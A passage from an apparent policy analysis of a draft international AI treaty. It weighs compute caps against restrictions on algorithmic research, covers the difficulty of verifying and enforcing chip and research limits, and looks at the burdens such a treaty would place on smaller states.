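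The paper gives three reasons. The first is that compute requirements are falling steadily. The second is that progress can come in jumps, which give governments little warning. Scher and colleagues count the transformer alone as worth around two years of ordinary progress. The third is that researchers might find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, develops the argument in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026. He rates the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. He considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of AI chips only "difficult". He gives no separate argument for the first rating, but the comparison suggests one. A government with enough support could find and collect chips that have spread too widely, but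 it could not make thousands of researchers forget a method they have read about.

He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. His earlier count of innovations supports this, because many of them would have been possible even under a strict compute cap. He adds that restrictions aimed at human researchers would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

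Barnett thinks compute limits would fail altogether if algorithmic progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, but he gives no date for this. As a rough guide, one H100 delivers about 1.25e22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If training a dangerous model would take 1e27 FLOP today, requirements would have to fall 80,000-fold before one H100 could do it in a year. That would take about ten years if requirements fell 3× a year, six years at 6×, and less than three at 60×. It would take somewhat longer for a slower consumer card to reach that point. Nobody has shown that the compute needed for a fixed ability can fall this far.

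Whether research restrictions are necessary depends on the purpose of the rules. A treaty that has to hold AI abilities constant for decades needs them, unless algorithmic progress stops by itself. If a government only wants a few years' warning or time to build defences, it can lower its compute thresholds as training requirements fall, without restricting research.

### Science, enforcement and small states

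The restrictions would seriously harm open science, because members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Better training methods also reduce energy use and let universities and hospitals do more with a few chips, so the ban would prevent benefits as well as risks. The exemption for specific applications may be hard to apply, because general methods often come from narrow work. The transformer, for instance, began as a method for machine translation.

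This proposal would hurt a fixed-size national cluster more than most, because the cluster's models improve mainly through published research. The other proposals all change which duties apply to those models, but this one would largely stop the models from getting better.

The draft says the restriction is normally a bad idea but points to precedents. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private research. The draft acknowledges that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. An American ban on publishing AI methods would face the same question, and it would affect a much larger field than nuclear weapons design.

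Critics also doubt that governments could enforce limits on AI development. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that a verification problem makes enforcement fundamentally different from enforcement under earlier regimes for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, but they say that most of the verification methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

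Physical inspections need no new technology and suit a cluster of the size considered here. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to find, and research is even harder to check because that means keeping track of people. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. A treaty could therefore enforce limits on a national cluster's chips much more easily than limits on the research that makes the cluster more capable.

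States with little compute can also object that the burden would fall on them while the United States and China kept control. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them. States outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips. The 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025 would stay in use, but a latecomer could not legally train a model with that much compute.

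The draft compensates smaller states to some extent. Council members would pay the regular budget, treaty members could still buy chips and run existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine. These concessions give small states access to AI but little say over it. Barnett suggests that governments go further, even without a halt, by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would prevent some states from building their own clusters to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.
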